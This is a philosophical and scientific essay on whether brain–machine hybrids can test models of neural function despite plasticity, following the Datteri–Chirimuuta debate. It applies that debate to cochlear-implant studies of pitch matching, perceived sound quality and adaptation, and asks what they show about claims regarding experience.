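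Datteri and Craver each have a point, because the strength of the evidence depends on how easily the brain adapts. A device's success supports a model to the extent that success was more likely if the model was right than if it was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device would work 90% of the time if it copied the replaced part correctly and 10% of the time if it did not. Success then favours the correct copy by nine to one. But if the brain can learn to use almost anything, a poor copy might work 80% of the time and a good one 95%, and success would favour the good copy by only about 1.2 to one. Datteri's optimism is therefore more reasonable for an untrained lamprey, and Craver's pessimism for a person who has had a year to get used to an implant.

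### Chirimuuta's two replies

Chirimuuta's first reply to Datteri is that his condition would rule out a large part of ordinary neuroscience. In a typical vision experiment, volunteers practise detecting faint patterns of black and white stripes until they stop improving, and then the researchers record their brain activity. The practice alters neurons in the visual cortex, for example by changing how much of the visual field a neuron responds to. The experiment has therefore modified the brain being studied, even without an implant. Similar doubts apply to a slice of brain tissue in a dish, which may not behave as it did inside the animal. Chirimuuta argues that if plasticity disqualifies the research on brain–computer interfaces, it should disqualify these experiments too.

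Chirimuuta recognises that Datteri worries about changes in the parts that the device did not replace, whereas in the vision experiment the part under study itself changes. She thinks the comparison holds anyway, because both kinds of change make the system in the laboratory different from the one that scientists want to understand.

Her second reply is that neuroscientists often want something other than a detailed map of a circuit, such as organisational principles that hold across many different circuits and still hold when a circuit changes. She proposes adding organisational validity to Craver's list. A model has organisational validity if it is organised in the same way as the biological system, for example if it encodes information in populations of about the same size and follows the same coding rules. Craver counted organisation as part of mechanistic validity, but Chirimuuta separates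 it because a model can get the organisation right while being wrong about which neurons do what.

Her leading example is Jose Carmena and colleagues' 2003 study of two monkeys. The monkeys first moved a cursor with a hand-held pole while a computer learned to predict their hand movements from their brain activity. The researchers then disconnected the pole and used the predictions to move the cursor, in some trials through a robotic arm. The monkeys' performance fell sharply, then improved with practice, and they eventually stopped moving their own arms.

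Carmena's team used this to investigate a long-running dispute about the motor cortex. Many of its neurons fire most strongly for movements in a particular direction. Some researchers think these preferences reflect the felt movement of the arm, and others a more abstract goal. After the switch to brain control, the preferences became weaker even while the monkeys were still moving the pole, which would be surprising if they reflected only the felt movement of the arm. The preferences weakened again when the arms stopped moving, then grew stronger as the monkeys got better at controlling the cursor, but never regained their original strength. The researchers concluded that the preferences depend partly on the feel of the arm and partly on the goal, which the monkeys could now follow only by sight.

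Chirimuuta argues that this conclusion answers a question about how the motor cortex works in general, though she does not insist that it is correct. She also argues that the plastic changes were the evidence for it, so an experiment that prevented such changes could not have produced the result.

She gives further examples from a list of principles that Miguel Nicolelis and Mikhail Lebedev drew up in 2009. One is that different groups of neurons can produce the same behaviour. Another is that the brain encodes movements in large populations of neurons rather than in single cells. Nicolelis and Lebedev support this with the finding that accurate control of a robotic limb takes about 50 neurons, although other laboratories have managed with fewer.

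This last example is weaker support for hybrids than it seems. Datteri observes that Carmena's study estimated how many neurons are needed from its first phase, in which the monkeys used their own arms and the device replaced nothing. Recording from many neurons at once was enough to make these estimates. The result about directional preferences is a better example, because it depended on separating the movement of the cursor from the movement of the arm.

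Chirimuuta acknowledges that her second reply also depends on an assumption, namely that the modified brain has not begun to work in a radically different way. Otherwise, a principle found in it would not apply to an unmodified brain. She therefore accepts Datteri's other two conditions and rejects only the ban on plasticity. She concedes that in some cases scientists may be unable to tell ordinary plasticity from a gross disturbance. She does not think this is true of research on brain–computer interfaces, because the changes it produces resemble those that occur when someone learns any motor skill. After brain damage, by contrast, other regions that work differently may take over the lost function.

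There is a risk of circularity here, because to know that a principle survives plastic change, researchers need evidence that it held before the change. Chirimuuta notes that most of the principles on Nicolelis and Lebedev's list also have support from research without implants. That support makes the principles more credible, but it also means that experiments with hybrids sometimes confirm what scientists already had reason to believe. A pattern that has appeared only in hybrids could be a product of adaptation.

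### Replacing a part and connecting to one

Datteri answered Chirimuuta in 2017 by distinguishing two experimental strategies, which he calls simulation-replacement and stimulation-connection. In simulation-replacement, researchers study the part of the system that the device replaces. They build a device that embodies a hypothesis about that part and check whether the hybrid behaves like the intact system, as in the lamprey experiment. In stimulation-connection, researchers study the living tissue connected to the device. They already know how the device behaves, and they measure how the tissue responds. Carmena's work on brain control uses this strategy, as do most of the studies that Chirimuuta defends.

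Datteri argues that the no-plasticity condition applies only to simulation-replacement. The condition is meant to prevent researchers from crediting the device with a success that the brain's adaptation made possible. A researcher who studies the adaptation itself does not risk making that error. In his view, Chirimuuta noticed that the two kinds of hybrid have the same structure and wrongly inferred that they must meet the same standards.

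The distinction also answers Chirimuuta's argument from ordinary neuroscience. A scientist who trains volunteers to detect stripes and then records from their visual cortex is studying the cortex directly. She is not inferring the nature of a missing part from the success of a substitute, so Datteri's condition does not apply. But Chirimuuta's underlying worry remains. To draw conclusions about people who have never practised the task, the scientist needs some reason to think that their brains work like the volunteers' brains.

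Chirimuuta had good grounds for her reading of Datteri's 2009 paper. By her account, he listed implants in the motor cortex among the systems that violate his condition, and used this to question what neuroscientists had claimed for them. In his 2017 reply, Datteri acknowledged that the earlier paper had not discussed the strategy most of these studies follow. Still, he had already written favourably about one kind of experiment in which plasticity was the object of study. *Computational analysis in vitro* (2005) describes a piece of lamprey brainstem that researchers kept alive in a dish and connected to a small mobile robot to study how its neurons behaved.

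On balance, Datteri's condition holds for the purpose he now gives it, and Chirimuuta is right that it should not apply to all research on hybrids. Their positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Datteri agrees that hybrids can reveal organisational principles, though he adds that studying plastic changes has also led to ideas about the layout of particular circuits. One experiment can even serve both purposes. In *Modeling postural control in the lamprey*, Kozlov, Aurell and Orlovsky (2001) built a mathematical model using results from work that combined living lampreys with robotics, and found that the signals from the reticulospinal neurons carry enough information to keep the body upright. Their conclusion is about the neurons connected to the device, whereas Zelenin's team had drawn one about the parts the device replaced.

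### What this means for claims about experience

Applying this debate to consciousness takes an extra step, because experimenters cannot measure an experience as they measure the angle of a platform and must rely on what people report and how they perform. The lamprey's spinal cord helped to cause a movement, whereas a piece of auditory cortex might help to cause an experience of sound or might be part of the experience's realizer, the physical process that makes up the experience. Block's objection to the neuron-replacement argument would therefore apply even if a device matched that piece of cortex perfectly and nothing else in the brain changed. Meeting the no-plasticity condition helps justify inferences about what a part does, but it does not settle whether doing the same thing is enough for experience.

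Within that limit, Datteri's distinction helps to sort the arguments that people might base on implants. Someone who infers from a user's good hearing that the implant does what the hair cells did is drawing a conclusion about the replaced part from the success of the whole. This has the form of a simulation-replacement argument, and it needs the strict condition. So would a future argument that a chip had taken over the role of a particular region of auditory cortex. Chirimuuta's defence of plasticity does not help in these cases, since she was defending a different kind of inference.

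The fairest test would be on someone who had only recently gone deaf. Current cochlear implants would probably fail it because their signal differs so much from a healthy cochlea's, but a better device might pass.

Other arguments concern the tissue that remains, such as the claim that a person can go on hearing while the connections in the auditory cortex change. Here plasticity is part of the evidence, as it was in Carmena's study, so the no-plasticity condition does not apply. Anyone making the claim has to show what changed in the cortex and what stayed the same in the experience.

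Claims about organisation may also need only the weaker condition that Chirimuuta accepts, that the brain still works by the same principles after adapting. Suppose that an electrode carries sound at 1,000 Hz to nerve cells that normally serve 2,000 Hz, and that after a year the user hears it at the pitch that a 1,000 Hz tone used to have. The claim that activity in those cells always produces the pitch of a 2,000 Hz tone, which is about specific tissue, would then be false. But the order of places along the nerve could still correspond to the order of pitches from low to high, because this claim about organisation does not depend on which cells carry which pitch. Showing that the ordering was not a product of the implant would also require evidence that people with normal hearing have it.

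The weaker condition is more reliable for some implant users than for others. An adult who lost their hearing late and then practises with an implant is doing something like learning a skill, which is the kind of change Chirimuuta considers harmless. A person born deaf is a harder case, because whole regions of their auditory cortex may now process other senses. This looks more like the large-scale reorganisation that follows brain damage, where Chirimuuta doubts that the same principles still apply. Conclusions about how normal hearing is organised are therefore safer when they are based on implant users who once had normal hearing.

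## What changes for the user: the sensation, the judgement of it, or its use

Implant users who say that their hearing has improved may mean different things. Suppose that a woman's brother sounds like a cartoon chipmunk when her cochlear implant is first activated, and a year later she says that he sounds much better. The sensation may have changed, so that his voice is now close to its old pitch. Her judgement may have changed, so that his voice is as high as ever but no longer seems odd to her. Or her use of the sensation may have changed, so that his voice still sounds high and odd but she understands far more of what he says.

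More than one of these can happen at once. They matter differently to an argument about experience, because only a changed sensation alters the pitch or tone of what she hears. They should also show up differently in tests:

| What changed | Matching sound in a normal ear | User's description | Words recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensation | Different from before | Probably different | More, fewer or the same |
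| Judgement | Same as before | More favourable | Need not change |
| Use | Same as before | Need not change | More |

Researchers can count the words any user recognizes and collect descriptions of what the user hears. It is harder to find out whether the sensation has changed, and the best method so far relies on people who have an implant in one ear and good hearing in the other.

### Matching an implant to the other ear

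Most people with cochlear implants hear poorly in both ears, so they can only compare the sound from the implant with their memory of hearing. Surgeons now also implant people who are deaf in only one ear. These users can listen to a sound through the implant, then to an ordinary sound in the good ear, and report whether the two are alike. People with partial hearing in the other ear can do the same within the range they still hear.

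The simplest version measures the pitch a listener hears from a single electrode. In *Pitch Matching between Electrical Stimulation of a Cochlear Implant and Acoustic Stimuli*, Tan, Martin and Svirsky (2017) alternated half a second of stimulation at one electrode with a half-second tone in the other ear. The listener adjusted the tone with a slider until the two had the same pitch. Each electrode was tested six times, with the tone starting at a random frequency between 20 and 10,000 Hz.

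There are two natural predictions for the result. If pitch depends only on which nerve cells respond, the match should lie at the natural frequency of the electrode's place in the cochlea. If the user has adapted completely, it should lie at the frequency that the processor sends to that electrode. The distance from complete adaptation, in octaves, is:

shift = log₂ (matched frequency ÷ programmed frequency)

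In many devices, the deepest electrode carries sound centred on 250 Hz. A user who matches that electrode's pitch to a 500 Hz tone hears the sound one octave too high.

Michael Dorman's group at Arizona State University matches whole sentences instead. *Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants* (Dorman, Natale and Stohl, 2026) describes the procedure. The patient hears a clean recording of a man's voice through the implant, then a copy in the normal ear, and tells the experimenter how to alter the copy to match. The experimenter can raise the pitch of the voice, flatten its intonation, blur its spectrum, filter out high or low frequencies, add a metallic ring, or shift the formants, the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth. Raising the formants makes the speaker sound smaller, because short vocal tracts have high formants. When the two sounds are as close as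 they can get, the patient rates their similarity from 1 to 10.

Two checks suggest that a good match captures much of what the patient hears. In the first, volunteers with two normal ears used the same procedure to match sounds the researchers had altered, and the researchers judged by ear that most matches rated 9.5 or higher were close to the target. In the second, the researchers switched off the deepest electrodes in five users and sent those frequencies to electrodes nearer the entrance of the cochlea. The users' matches shifted upward in frequency, as expected, by as much as 150 Hz in the formants or 20 Hz in voice pitch.

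The method can also bias the pitch match. The review *Considerations for Fitting Cochlear Implants Bimodally and to the Single-Sided Deaf* reports that the range of tones on offer can move the result by more than two-thirds of an octave, and that the starting frequency and loudness also affect it. Tan and colleagues therefore checked whether final matches depended on where the slider started, and flagged the electrodes for which they did. *Pitch Matching in Cochlear Implant Users With Single-Sided Deafness* adds that the kind of comparison sound can affect the match. Few electrodes sound like a pure tone, so listeners matching pitch have to ignore other differences between the sounds.

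Sentence matching avoids that difficulty, but only about a third of the patients in Dorman's studies could produce a close match. Others may lack the vocabulary to describe the changes they need. One patient, a professional sound engineer, reached a perfect 10 only after adding a constant low drone at 174 Hz and compressing the range of loudness, which most patients would not think to ask for. *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech* (Dennison, Berg and colleagues, 2026) reports average ratings of 9.3 for speech but only about 6.7 for music, and one participant gave the best musical match a zero. It also cites work in which settings perfected on one sentence scored lower on new ones.

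Even a perfect pitch match only compares one ear with the other. If the match changes over a year, the pitch heard in the implanted ear may have fallen, or the pitch heard in the other ear may have risen. Stable hearing tests in the other ear make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

### Evidence that pitch shifts

The largest shifts occur in users of the Hybrid implant, a short array that reaches only about 10 mm into the cochlea to spare the low-frequency hearing deeper inside. Its deepest electrode lies where a healthy cochlea responds to roughly 2,800 to 4,700 Hz, but the processor usually assigns it much lower frequencies, so the mismatch is far greater than with an ordinary array.

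Five Hybrid users have pitch matches spanning two to five years. The pitch of the deepest electrode fell clearly in three users, by more than two octaves in two of them. It rose slightly in the fourth, and the fifth ended up matching the electrode to two different frequencies. Users with shorter records varied even more. One person's match rose from 300 Hz at activation to as high as 4,000 Hz by three months, then fell. Matches also differed by up to an octave between sessions, so only the largest shifts clearly exceed the noise. Tan and colleagues count 5 of 12 users in these early studies whose pitch fell to the programmed frequency.

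In the early results, pitch tended to fall for users who started with the highest pitches and rise for those who started lower. Adaptation towards an intermediate programmed frequency would produce this pattern, but so would noisy measurements, because an extreme first result is usually followed by a less extreme one.

Later work makes noise a less plausible explanation. Reiss, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Plasticity in Human Pitch Perception Induced by Tonotopically Mismatched Electro-Acoustic Stimulation*, found pitch shifts of up to three octaves in Hybrid users, in directions that reduced the mismatch between the implant and acoustic hearing. The trend was clearest when the frequencies sent to each electrode changed during the study. In some users, the pitch shift reversed direction after this change. Measurement noise or a slow change in the nerve or the electrodes would be unlikely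 to cause a reversal when an audiologist changes the program.

Reiss, Lowder and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of extreme tonotopic mismatches between bilateral cochlear implants*, studied a person with a 10 mm electrode array in one ear and a 24 mm array in the other. Both processors covered the same range, from 188 to 7,938 Hz, so electrodes that carried the same frequency stimulated places two to three octaves apart. If place alone fixed pitch, an electrode in one ear should have matched the pitch of the electrode at the same depth in the other. After two and three years of use, electrodes that matched in pitch were closer to matching in programmed frequency than in depth. These results show that the same frequency had come to produce roughly the same pitch in both ears, but not which ear's pitch had changed. The measurements also began only after two years of use, so the inference that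 the pitches were once further apart rests on where the electrodes lay.

Perceived pitch shifts less reliably in users of full-length arrays. One study tested 19 users who had some hearing in the other ear, from activation to at least a year later. In some, pitches moved towards the programmed frequencies. In most, either the pitches did not change or those of several electrodes dropped to nearly the same low note. Users with better low-frequency hearing were more likely to shift towards the programmed frequencies.

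This convergence can be a change for the worse, because two electrodes that once differed in pitch may come to share the same one. However, the users' ability to tell electrodes apart did not follow these pitch changes, which suggests that they were relying on some other quality, such as timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note.

Tan and colleagues compared 16 adults at different stages of implant use, 15 of whom could match pitches reliably. Two matched their electrodes to the programmed frequencies almost perfectly, and five more did so except at one or two of the deepest electrodes. Three gave matches about halfway between the programmed frequencies and the natural frequencies of the places stimulated, and two gave matches closer to the natural frequencies. The other three heard pitches lower than the programmed frequencies.

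On average, users heard the four deepest electrodes 1.2 octaves below the natural frequency of the electrodes' place in the cochlea and 0.2 octaves above the programmed frequency. The 0.2-octave average makes adaptation look more complete than it was, because users who heard their electrodes too low partly cancel out those who heard them too high. The average size of the error, regardless of direction, is about 0.45 octaves in Tan and colleagues' figures, or between five and six semitones.

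The distance from the natural frequency is also an imperfect measure of adaptation. After only two days of implant use, one participant heard the deepest electrodes about 0.7 octaves lower than their place in the cochlea would predict. Five other people, with long electrode arrays and one good ear, gave pitch matches lower than the standard map predicts even before their implants were activated. Part of the gap that looks like learning may therefore come from errors in the map, or from current reaching nerve cells some distance from the electrode. Repeated tests of the same person, like those on Hybrid users, are better evidence of adaptation.

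### A high voice that comes to seem normal

Dorman, Natale and colleagues (2022), in *Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist*, followed five women who were deaf in one ear and heard normally with the other. Their electrode arrays were fairly short, so the implant delivered speech frequencies to places in the cochlea tuned between one and two octaves too high. Each woman matched a sentence twice, on average at 8 and 35 months after activation. Shortly before the second match, each also described how the implant sounded and how she remembered it sounding at the start.

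Four of the five remembered the sound as "chipmunk-like", and "distorted" and "computer-like" were also common choices. By the second test, four of the five called the sound "normal", but their matches changed much less than their descriptions. In the table, a shift of 0 means the matching voice needed no change in that respect.

| Patient | Months of use | Formant shift (Hz) | Voice pitch shift (Hz) | Sentence score | Later called it "normal" |
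|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 → 39 | +150 → +100 | +80 → +80 | 76% → 62% | Yes |
| 2 | 3 → 17 | +100 → +140 | +10 → +10 | 65% → 72% | Yes |
| 3 | 6 → 30 | +320 → +320 | +10 → +10 | 77% → 58% | Yes |
| 4 | 10 → 41 | 0 → +500 | 0 → +50 | 76% → 63% | No |
| 5 | 20 → 47 | +80 → 0 | +30 → +30 | 71% → 62% | Yes |

Patient 1 shows the contrast most clearly. At 39 months she described the sound of her implant as clear, crisp, detailed, dynamic, full, lush, normal and rich. Yet to match it, the experimenter had to raise the pitch of the man's voice by 80 Hz and its formants by 100 Hz. The recorded voices averaged about 130 to 140 Hz, so the pitch rose by about eight semitones, into the usual range of a woman's voice. The experimenter then flattened the intonation to a quarter of its normal extent, blurred the spectrum heavily, removed everything below 400 Hz and added a metallic ring. Patient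 1 rated the result 9.8 out of 10 for similarity to what she heard through the implant.

Her sensation had changed in some ways since the first match at 2.7 months. The 80 Hz rise in pitch was the same, but the formant shift was a third smaller, and she no longer needed a phasing effect or a cut in the highest frequencies. But the first match had normal intonation and only slight blurring. Some of these differences may come from the matching itself, since the later match was closer, but they do not amount to a return to a normal voice.

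Dorman and colleagues suggest that "normal" may mean "familiar". When the implant is first activated, a brother's voice does not match the listener's stored representation of it. After months of hearing the voice while looking at his face, the listener has formed a new representation that does match. In brain imaging studies, familiar and unfamiliar voices have produced different patterns of communication between the brain's voice regions, so familiarity could affect how a voice seems without lowering its pitch. In their 2026 review, Dorman and colleagues distinguish between the presence of an abnormality and its salience. The listener can still hear the high pitch when attending to it, but it no longer stands out in everyday listening.

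A survey of 255 ordinary implant users, described in the same review, fits this account. About 20% remembered the sound as "clear" soon after activation, whereas about 66% called it clear after several years. Early on, users of shorter arrays were more likely than users of long ones to choose words such as "treble-y" and "metallic", but this difference later disappeared. Experienced users of short and long arrays still produce different matches, though, when similar ones would be expected if the sensations themselves had become so similar. In *Close approximations to the sound of a cochlear implant*, Dorman, Natale and colleagues (2024) tested ten users of a 28 mm array, who rated their matches 9.5 or higher. These matches were either muffled or fairly clean, and few needed raised formants.

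With only five patients, the evidence that the sensations are stable is suggestive at best. Patients 2 and 3 needed a rise of only 10 Hz in voice pitch, little more than a semitone. Patient 5's formant shift disappeared. Patient 4's sensation apparently became much more abnormal, but she rated her first match only 7, so the starting point is unreliable. The patients described activation from memory, and people who now like their implant may exaggerate how bad it used to sound. But Patient 1's match and her description date from about the same time, so faulty memory cannot explain the difference between them.

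### Why the findings conflict

Reiss's and Dorman's results are less contradictory than they seem, partly because they measure different things. A pitch match involves one electrode, whereas a voice involves many at once. One of Dorman's patients matched speech through the implant to a very muffled voice that contained only frequencies between 400 and 1,000 Hz, but matched individual electrodes to tones from 110 to 3,575 Hz, a range of five octaves. An electrode's pitch could therefore shift a long way without an equal change in how voices sound.

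An electrode's "pitch" may not be what a musician would call pitch. Marozeau, Gnansia and colleagues (2020), in *The sound sensation of a pure tone in cochlear implant recipients*, studied ten people with one good ear, six of whom did the tests at both 3 and 12 months. The researchers sent pure tones of 250 and 1,050 Hz through the processor. On average, participants matched them to tones of 506 and 901 Hz, and these matches did not change significantly between sessions. Neither the electrode's position nor its programmed frequency band predicted individual matches well.

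The participants then built a richer comparison sound by adjusting first a filter that controlled its brightness, then the spacing of its components and the base frequency from which the components were calculated. They set the filter much brighter for the higher tone than for the lower one, but the base frequencies they chose for the two tones did not differ significantly. Marozeau and colleagues conclude that moving from one electrode to another changes timbre more than pitch. If so, some of the shifts in other studies may be shifts in brightness that listeners had to report as changes in pitch because the task allowed no other answer.

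One result did suggest adaptation. The base frequency of the matching sound fell from 552 Hz at three months to 264 Hz at twelve, just over an octave. However, most of the sounds were inharmonic, so their base frequency did not determine their pitch. Base frequency was also the only one of five measures to change significantly over time (p = 0.035), and a standard correction for testing five measures would require a p-value below 0.01. The study is therefore weak evidence of a changed sensation, and it does not rule out that most adaptation had already happened by three months.

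Dorman's study could also have missed early changes, although Patients 1 and 2 made their first matches at about three months. Tan and colleagues suggest that the findings may also disagree because pitch shifts only when the listener needs it to. People with deeply inserted arrays start with a smaller mismatch. People with one normal ear can follow a conversation without the implant, so they have little reason to relearn its frequencies. In an earlier study of such people, pitch changed over time only in one participant, whose array had moved.

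This explanation does not fit the Hybrid results easily. Reiss's work suggests that a conflict between electric and acoustic hearing drives the shift, and users with better low-frequency hearing adapted more. A normal ear should produce the clearest conflict, yet Dorman's patients mostly kept their high voices. Perhaps adaptation needs both a conflict and a reason to resolve it. Hybrid users have both, because they have usable low-frequency hearing but depend on the implant for high frequencies. No study has yet tested this by comparing Hybrid users with people who have one normal ear under the same mismatch.

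At least one person with good hearing in the other ear seems to have overcome a very large mismatch. This patient, whom Dorman and colleagues describe in their 2026 review, had a very short insertion. The deepest electrode received sound centred on 291 Hz at a place that normally responds to 1,357 Hz, more than two octaves too high. Yet the voice that matched what the patient heard through the implant had its pitch raised by only 15 Hz, with no reported shift in formants, though it was somewhat muffled. Dorman and colleagues take this as proof that the auditory system can compensate for a large mismatch. But a single match can't show whether the voice had ever sounded high to this patient, so it is unclear how much of the compensation was learned.

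Most likely, the pitch heard from individual electrodes shifts greatly in some users, while for others voices heard through a short array can keep sounding high-pitched for years. The studies are too small to show which outcome is more common among implant users in general.

### What word scores leave out

Word scores are the most common measure of adaptation, but they combine two steps. Let S be the way the auditory system turns the implant's signal into a sensation, and U the way the listener turns that sensation into words. Then:

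words recognised = U(S(signal))

A score can rise because S has changed, because U has changed, or both. Suppose a user confuses "sip" and "ship" at activation and tells them apart a year later. The two hisses may have come to sound more different, or they may sound just as they did and the user has learned that the slightly duller one means "sh". The test records the same improvement either way. The formula does not include whether the voice seems normal. It is also a simplification, since the brain might identify words partly through processes that never become conscious.

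Studies of pitch give examples of this independence. In the long-term Hybrid users, consonant scores stayed level or rose slightly while the pitch of an electrode fell by two octaves. Later pitch did not predict how well users understood speech. Among Dorman's five patients, the average sentence score fell from 73% to 63% while four of them came to call the sound normal. Five scores are too few to establish a real decline, but they are not evidence that a sound has to become more useful before it seems normal.

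Two listeners can recognise speech about equally well and still hear very different things. A vocoder is a program that reduces speech to a few frequency bands, much as an implant does, and people with normal hearing often recognise about as many vocoded words as implant users recognise through their devices. But when people with an implant and one normal ear compared the two sounds, they rated the vocoders' similarity to the implant at only 1.7 and 2.9 out of 10 on average, according to Dennison and colleagues.

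Combining word scores with sound matching would help, but researchers often measure the two in separate groups of people. Mo and colleagues, for example, excluded people with single-sided deafness from their year-long study because the good ear might have confounded the results. The users whose speech scores are most informative often have no normal ear to match the sound against.

### Consequences for the argument from implants

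The argument from implants requires that experience continued or returned and that nothing else changed that could explain this. A changed sensation is the most serious problem for this requirement. If an electrode sounds two octaves lower after three years, the same current at the same place now produces a different percept, and no change in the device explains the difference. Adaptation in the brain would then mediate the experience itself, not only test scores.

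A change in judgement is less of a concern here, because Patient 1's match had the same 80 Hz rise in voice pitch at 2.7 months and at 39 months. Three more years of learning therefore do not explain that feature of what she heard. She had regained hearing in that ear, but her match indicates that her old hearing had not come back, even if the word "normal" might suggest it had. What she heard differed from ordinary hearing in ways she could identify when asked.

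Patient 1 is unlike Joe, Chalmers's half-silicon man who is wrong about his own experience, because she could report the differences once she compared her two ears. She may not have made an error at all, if by "normal" she meant that this was how people usually sounded through her implant. Casual descriptions of experience like hers can therefore be misleading.

If only the use of the sensation changes, plasticity does little to weaken the argument. The hypothetical patient who went from recognizing 30% of words to 60% may have learned to get more words from the same sounds. If so, a defender of the argument could rely on what she heard soon after activation and set the later gain aside, and the gain would not give a critic evidence that living tissue had supplied the sensation.

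That defence works only if the experience consists of pitch, loudness and timbre. A sentence arguably sounds different to someone who understands it than to someone who hears only babble, even if all three are the same. If so, some changes in use are also changes in experience, and the same could be true when a voice becomes familiar. Matching the sound to the other ear would be unlikely to reveal either change, because the listener would understand the sentence and recognise the voice with either ear.

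## Where the learning happens and what it cannot supply

Ma and colleagues point out louder stimulation and refitting as two causes of improvement outside the brain. Another is the change in electrical contact between the electrodes and the ear in the months after activation.

### Changes in the ear and the device

Electrode impedance is how strongly an electrode and the tissue around it oppose electric current. In *Effect of Chronic Stimulation and Stimulus Level on Temporal Processing*, Carlyon, Guérit and colleagues (2018) found that it fell somewhat in new users on the day of activation, and less during a session two months later. An implant sets the current and adjusts the voltage to maintain it, so a moderate change in impedance has little effect on the nerve. The change matters more if the device reaches its maximum voltage, or if changes in the tissue redirect the current.

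The current that the same participants found comfortable rose by an average of 1.7 decibels, or about a fifth, in two months. A stronger current may give the nerve a clearer signal even if the brain has learned nothing.

Refitting can have the same effect. Távora-Vieira, Wedekind and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical auditory evoked potential in cochlear implant users*, played the speech sounds "m", "g", "t" and "s" to 108 adult users and recorded the cortex's response from the scalp. If any sound produced no response, they changed the device's settings and tried again until all four sounds produced one. Someone who could not hear "s" before an adjustment might hear it immediately afterwards.

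Not every change in the brain's activity counts as plasticity. In a healthy ear, outer hair cells sharpen the vibration of the cochlea's membrane. When these cells die, nerve fibres immediately respond less selectively to frequency, and so do cells all the way up the auditory pathway. Fallon, Irvine and Shepherd (2008), in *Cochlear implants and brain plasticity*, regard this as a passive result of altered input. They reserve "plasticity" for active changes in the properties of nerve cells, but admit that the two can be hard to tell apart.

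### Learning or louder stimulation?

Carlyon and colleagues tested whether people with new implants got better at a very simple task, telling fast pulses from slow ones. They first tested nine adults on the day their implants were activated, after each had listened to speech through the implant for about ten minutes. They repeated the tests two months later, and again at six months with the seven still available. The tests bypassed the speech processor and sent half-second trains of pulses to a single electrode, so refitting the processor could not directly affect the results.

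In one task, participants heard two pulse trains with rates around 120 pulses per second and chose the one with the higher pitch. At activation, the rates had to differ by about 23% for them to do this reliably, and two months later by 16%. These figures exclude one participant who found the task very difficult. In the other task, participants ranked eight pulse rates by pitch. Pitch rises with pulse rate only up to a limit, which increased from 357 to 485 pulses per second. Neither measure changed significantly between two and six months.

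Familiarity with the procedure probably does not explain the higher limit. Participants did the ranking task twice in each session and were no better the second time, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. Stronger stimulation is a more plausible explanation, because the experimenters always set the current to a comfortable level, and that level was higher at two months than at activation.

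To see how much this mattered, they varied the current in 11 experienced users. More current did not raise the limit in three results from one maker's unusually deep electrodes. Without those results, the limit averaged 456 pulses per second at a comfortable level, which was 29% higher than with about 1.2 decibels less current (353) and 44% higher than with about 2.3 decibels less (315). The new users' gain of 36%, with 1.7 decibels more current, falls between these figures, so the extra current could account for all of it.

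At nine months, the team retested six of the new users with roughly the same currents as on the day of activation, which now sounded soft to them. The upper limit had risen clearly in one person and fallen in another. At low pulse rates, four of the six did better than at activation and one did worse, but practice may have helped, because this task did give feedback. According to Carlyon and colleagues, the evidence that users improved independently of current is tentative. They also found that the people whose comfortable level rose most did not gain most, but this is weak evidence against an explanation by current, because the experienced users differed so much in how current affected them.

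How to interpret the results depends on why users accept more current. If people are nervous on the first day and report sounds as louder than they seem, the fair comparison is at equal current, where there was no consistent improvement. If the nerve or its first connections in the brainstem have begun to pass on a weaker signal, the fair comparison is at equal loudness, and later stages of the pathway would have become better at handling the timing of the same input.

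The cortex may also adapt to loud stimulation, letting the audiologist turn up the current, which makes cells in the midbrain fire more precisely. The change in the brain would then improve hearing by changing what the device does. The earlier division of an implant's total effect into a direct effect and an effect through the brain assumed fixed device settings. If the settings respond to changes in the brain, higher current is one of the mediators.

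The improvement in timing, whatever caused it, seems to have ended within about two months. It is unlikely to explain much of the later rise in speech scores, although a test of nine people on one electrode each is too small to rule that out.

### Signs of change in the brain

Scalp recordings suggest that the human cortex goes on changing for longer. In *Change in Speech Perception and Auditory Evoked Potentials over Time*, Purdy and Kelly (2016) recorded 10 adults' responses to tones on five occasions between activation and nine months. P2, a positive voltage that typically peaks about a fifth of a second after a sound begins, grew for tones of 1,000 and 4,000 Hz but not for 250 Hz, and was still growing at nine months. N1, an earlier part of the response, changed differently from person to person. The cortex's response to an occasional odd sound in a repetitive series was detectable in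 60% of participants at first and in all of them by the end, though its timing did not change significantly.

The year-long study by Mo and colleagues gives some reason to think that a larger response in the cortex reflects more than a stronger signal from the ear. Participants followed one story while others played at the sides of the room. The cortex's response to the attended story grew earlier and by more than its response to the competing ones, whereas a stronger signal from the ear should have increased both. The distribution of the response over the scalp also shifted, which suggests that different groups of cells had begun to contribute. However, a clearer signal would also have made the voices easier to separate, so a change in the ear or the device could explain part of the difference.

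Animal experiments can intervene in the brain directly. In *Locus coeruleus activity improves cochlear implant performance*, Glennon, Zhu and colleagues studied the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem that promotes learning. They trained rats with normal hearing to respond to one sound and ignore others, then deafened them, gave them cochlear implants and trained them again. According to Hearing Health Matters, rats whose locus coeruleus was stimulated could do the task within three days of implantation, while the others took up to 16 days. Because the stimulation acted on the brain rather than the ear or the implant, the result is good evidence that the pace of change in the brain limited how fast the rats improved.

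The same laboratory studied how training changes single cells in the auditory cortex. Each cell receives excitation, which makes it more likely to fire, and inhibition, which makes it less likely. In a healthy cortex the two usually rise and fall together as the sound changes, which helps the cell respond to some sounds and not others. *Distinct cortical encoding of acoustic and electrical cochlear stimulation* (Hight, Insanally and colleagues, 2025) reports that before training, cells responded erratically to the implant and their inhibition did not match their excitation. After training, the two matched across the implant's electrodes. A change in the electrodes or the current would not obviously produce this, because it would have to align two separate inputs to the cell.

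Experiments on deaf cats show that how the brain changes depends on what the device sends. Fallon and colleagues describe experiments in which long-term stimulation at one place in the cochlea enlarged the area of the midbrain that responded to it. When experimenters stimulated two places at different times, the areas stayed separate or became more sharply defined. When they stimulated both places at once, the areas merged. The brain learned the pattern in its input even when that pattern blurred the difference between two electrodes.

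Change can begin near the start of the auditory pathway. Carlyon and colleagues describe work on cats deaf from birth, in which several months of stimulation restored a nearly normal structure to the large synapses where the auditory nerve meets the brainstem, but only in cats implanted at three months of age and not in those implanted at six months. In children, the nerve's own response to a pulse came slightly sooner after a year of implant use, at the same current. The shift was under 50 millionths of a second, which is probably too small to matter for the task in Carlyon and colleagues' study, where listeners needed timing differences of about a thousandth of a second at low pulse rates.

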